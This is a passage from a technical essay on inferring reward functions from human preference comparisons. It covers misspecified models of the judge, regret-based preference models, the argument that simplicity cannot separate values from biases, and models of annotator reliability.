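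An error in the map can make the weights much less accurate. Under the earlier a priori rule, with a source condition of order ½ and R = 1, λ equals the total error, and the error in the weights is about the square root of λ, up to constants. If δ is 0.001 and the map is exact, the rule gives 1,000 gradient steps of size 1 and an error of about 0.03 in the weights. If the map adds 0.05 to the total error, the rule gives 20 steps and the error in the weights rises to 0.226. Collecting labels until δ is zero lowers it only to 0.224.

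Stopping earlier protects the weak directions, where a small error in the map would otherwise become a large error in the weights. It does little to reduce a bias in a strong direction. For example, if tone varies a lot within compared pairs, so that its eigenvalue is 0.25, ridge with λ = 0.01 only reduces the bias from 0.5 to 0.48.

The treatment also needs a value for h, which is harder to get than the noise level. *A modified discrepancy principle to attain optimal convergence rates under unknown noise* (2021) handles noise of any unknown distribution, provided the measurements can be repeated. But it requires the singular value decomposition of the forward map (its directions and their strengths), so it assumes that the map is right. Repeated labels can't reveal a bias that all the judges share. A developer who sets h to zero because the model fits well will stop too late, while too high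 a guess will discard real preferences.

Measuring h requires evidence from outside the ordinary comparisons. A developer could rewrite answers in a different tone without changing their content, then ask judges to compare the two versions. With four hundred such comparisons, the developer could estimate the effect of tone with a standard error of 0.1, but would still have to decide whether the effect is a bias or a legitimate preference.

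### Which errors do harm

Some wrong models of the judge are harmless, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies which ones when rewards are inferred from behaviour. The learner assumes one rule for turning rewards into policies, but the person follows another. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward that would produce the observed policy under the assumed rule. The mistake is harmless if this reward has the same best policies as the true one or, on a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

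| Assumed rule | Mistakes that preserve the best policies | Mistakes that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | a wrong temperature |
| Reward plus a bonus for randomness | no simple description | a wrong weight on the bonus |

The Boltzmann-rational row is fairly encouraging, because the learner can be quite wrong about how people err. But our judges don't meet its condition, because they choose the worse answer more often than the better one when a hesitant answer is better by less than 0.5.

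All three rules also need the right discount factor and the right transition probabilities. Suppose a person discounts by 0.99 per step and the learner assumes 0.98. The learner can't detect potential shaping of the form 0.98Φ(next state) − Φ(current state). At the person's discount factor, this shaping equals harmless shaping minus 0.01Φ(next state). If Φ is 1,000 at some state, the learned reward contains a hidden penalty of 10 for entering it.

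Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how large such errors can be. They remove the parts of a reward that don't affect how it ranks policies, scale what is left to length one, and take half the distance between two rewards. This gives 0 for rewards that rank policies identically and 1 for opposite rewards. They prove that any mistake in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the scaled rewards. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary by much more than is needed for this result to apply.

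They also prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. A person who values one action 0.001 more than another chooses it 50.025% of the time, so a shift of 0.05 percentage points makes the other action look better. This is less alarming than it sounds, because acting on the wrong preference loses only 0.001 in true reward, even though the rescaling counts the reversal as the largest possible error.

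The discount example is more serious, but it depends on a very large Φ. A limit on the size of rewards would exclude it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of rewards could avoid some of their negative results, if the true reward stays in the set. Comparisons of single responses involve no discount factor or transitions, so these two theorems don't apply to them directly.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) agree that small, adversarially chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward. But they also give conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Many of their results assume that the log-likelihood is strongly concave, meaning that it curves by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so there are no weak directions. Skalse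 and Abate object that nobody has shown when this assumption holds.

*Human irrationality* (2021) inferred rewards from simulated people with various biases and found that assuming everyone was Boltzmann-rational reduced accuracy far more than the choice of bias did. Some biases even made inference easier when the learner knew about them. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to notice. A learner that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the near reward is almost as good as the far one.

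The learner makes similar mistakes when it is wrong about which options a person had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper can't judge a cheaper product on its merits, and a robot that doesn't account for this infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. Likewise, if an annotator can't check the code in two answers, the reward model may learn to reward neat formatting. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst under the true reward among the options the learner assumes they had, and the learner moves towards the opposite reward.

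### Regret instead of summed reward

Comparisons of longer behaviour raise the question of what people are judging. The usual model adds up the rewards within each clip. By that standard, a car that speeds towards a wall but hasn't yet hit it does better than one that escapes with a scrape. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to *regret* instead. When actions have certain results, the regret of a clip is

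best attainable return from its start − (reward earned + best attainable return from its end).

Suppose a traveller receives a reward of −1 for every step until reaching a goal. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both total −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that judges will split evenly between them. The clips' regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of judges will prefer the clip of steps towards the goal.

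To test the two models, Knox and colleagues had people compare clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. They first taught participants the rewards as sums of money, with 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. They could check the forward map directly only because they had supplied the reward themselves. After excluding participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The held-out loss was 0.62 nats for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

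The better model, based on regret, also needed fewer labels. With about 18 to 90 preferences, rewards fitted under it led to near-optimal policies more often than those fitted under the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies. The researchers had added some pairs purely to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than a random policy without them.

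One reason is that comparing the summed rewards of equally long clips can't reveal a constant added to every reward. If a fit raises every reward by 2, a step with a reward of -1 now has a reward of 1, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Under the regret model, the shift is detectable because it changes which actions are best.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) then asked what a developer learns by assuming that people's preferences depend on summed reward when they actually depend on regret. The fit converges to the *optimal advantage*, which is an action's value minus that of the best action available. This is 0 for the best action in every state and negative for the others, so a policy that maximizes it as though it were a reward is still optimal, even though the forward map is wrong. This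 may be why the usual model works as well as it does.

That conclusion holds only if the fit is accurate. If the moves between two neighbouring states score 0.1 instead of 0, an agent can go back and forth between them and collect 0.1 per step forever. Taking the highest-scoring action in each state avoids the loop and needs no further policy training. The optimal advantage also depends on what the environment makes possible, so we shouldn't expect it to transfer to a new environment.

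Chatbot developers usually score each reply as though the conversation ended there. Knox and colleagues argue that regret better justifies this practice. If annotators judge how good a decision the reply was, the score already accounts for the rest of the conversation.

### Can simplicity separate values from mistakes?

Knox and colleagues could choose between two forward maps because they knew the reward. A developer usually knows neither the reward nor the right forward map. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a developer can't learn both from the data, even with the help of a preference for simple explanations.

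1. A person's behaviour is the result of a *planner*, which contains all their biases and abilities, acting on a reward.
2. Every reward fits every behaviour, given a suitable planner. The planner can ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless.
3. More observation doesn't help. The argument already grants the learner perfect knowledge of what the person does in every situation.
4. The learner therefore needs a prior, and the natural choice favours the planner and reward that the shortest computer program can describe.
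5. Some absurd pairs are almost as short as possible. A short program can compute the behaviour from any pair, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. One absurd pair consists of a planner that maximizes immediate reward and a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. Another has a reward of zero and a planner that ignores it.
6. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds little to the program. The reversed person wants the opposite of everything and always fails to get it.
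7. The pair that we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones.

Steps 2, 5 and 6 have proofs, given a suitable programming language, but Armstrong and Mindermann offer the last step as a conjecture. Their evidence is that a realistic account of human bias needs a great deal of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and may change their minds.

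The step about reversal is weaker than it looks, because each extra bit of program halves a pair's probability under this prior. If the reversal takes ten extra bits, the original is still about 1,000 times more probable. But if the conjecture is true, the absurd pairs are shorter than the reasonable one, so the prior favors them.

A critic could object that the same argument would undermine any physical theory, since one can also build a contrived twin of the theory that makes identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two authors, replies that the choice between such twins is irrelevant in physics because both predict equally well. The choice matters for preferences, because a machine designed to help would do opposite things for a person and their reversed twin.

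The argument applies when we have to find the forward map as well as the reward. It doesn't work as an objection to regularization in general, because ridge, early stopping and the other methods choose among rewards for a fixed forward map, and their theorems still hold. Deblurring has the same difficulty when we know neither the blur nor the original picture. A simple explanation, that the original looked exactly like the blurred photograph and no blur was added, then fits perfectly.

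Yet the problem remains when we fix the forward map, because we replace the search with an unstated assumption about the judge. The Bradley-Terry model attributes everything systematic in a judge's choices to the reward. This is close to the absurd pair in which whatever the person does earns a reward of 1. In the tone example, the labels determine only the sum of the value of confidence and the bias towards it, which is 0.5. A value of 0.5 with no bias fits as well as a value of 0 with a bias of 0.5, and a source condition can't be used to distinguish them because it concerns only the reward.

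### Assumptions and data that could help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learners need *normative assumptions* about what people value or when they are mistaken, which no observation can supply. They don't consider this hopeless, because people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes and so must already share such assumptions.

Almost nobody thinks that an answer is better because it appeared first on the screen, so a developer can show each pair in a random order and treat any effect of position as error. If judges add 0.5 to the score of whichever answer comes first, random ordering only reduces the estimated gap between two answers from 1 to 0.94.

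Richer models of the judge include findings from psychology, such as short-sightedness or a dislike of risk. Skalse and Abate report that inference improves as the model becomes more accurate, but they don't expect any model to be entirely right. They also describe an attempt to learn the model of the judge from data in a separate step, which ran into considerable practical difficulties.

Another approach is to use feedback with different biases. If accuracy is what matters here, and a test shows that confident answers are no more factually accurate than hesitant ones, then the value of tone is 0 and the whole 0.5 is bias. Combining demonstrations with comparisons can help in the same way, unless the people who provide them share the bias.

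The same judges can also supply data in which their bias varies. Suppose the effect of tone falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when they have time to check the facts. The answers haven't changed, so the difference of 0.4 comes from the judging conditions. We still need a normative assumption to conclude that the slower judgement is closer to the truth, though most people would accept this one.

### Judges who want different things

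So far we have assumed that all judges share one true reward. If they don't, the fitted reward may match no judge's. Suppose 70% of judges prefer A to B by a reward gap of 1, and 30% prefer B to A by a gap of 4. A then wins 51.7% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives it an advantage of 0.07, whereas the average of the judges' own gaps is 0.5 in favour of B. The signs differ because σ flattens large gaps, so a strong preference shifts the win rate little more than a moderate one. The average is also disputable, because it assumes that one person's unit of reward equals another's.

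Recent work models differences in reliability. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, assume that worker s prefers A to B with probability

σ(β_s(r(A) − r(B))),

where β_s is 1 for an ideal worker, 0 for one who answers at random and −1 for one who deliberately answers the wrong way round. They estimate the rewards and all the β_s together, without a set of questions whose answers are known.

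On 250,249 judgements of which of two faces was older, Shejole and colleagues' method ranked 79.2% of pairs correctly, against 79.0% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The dataset's organizers had already removed unreliable workers. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial bad workers, up to 44% of the total, the ordinary model became much worse and theirs held up well. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, their method was 69.6% accurate and the ordinary model 68.0%, and an older reliability model did slightly better than both.

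Their likelihood contains the reversal from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Changing the sign of every reward and every β_s leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we can't tell from the comparisons whether the workers are mostly honest or mostly adversarial. Centring and rescaling the rewards doesn't settle it either. We have to assume that most workers are trying to answer correctly. That is safe when workers judge the ages of faces but riskier for matters of taste, where a minority with different values can be misclassified as adversaries. If 80% of workers like short answers and 20% like long ones, the minority gets a negative β_s, and their votes for long answers become evidence for short ones.

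A shared bias also remains, because β_s only rescales or reverses a common reward. Shejole and colleagues describe an alternative, Bias-Aware Ranking from Pairwise comparisons (BARP), that gives each judge a separate bias towards particular groups of items. If we treat confident answers as such a group, one judge might add 0.2 for tone and another 0.8. If tone has a single true value, at least one of them is biased. But a true value of 0 with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 fits exactly as well as a true value of 0.5 with biases of −0.3 and 0.3. A ridge penalty on the biases would choose the second, which amounts to assuming that the judges are right on average.
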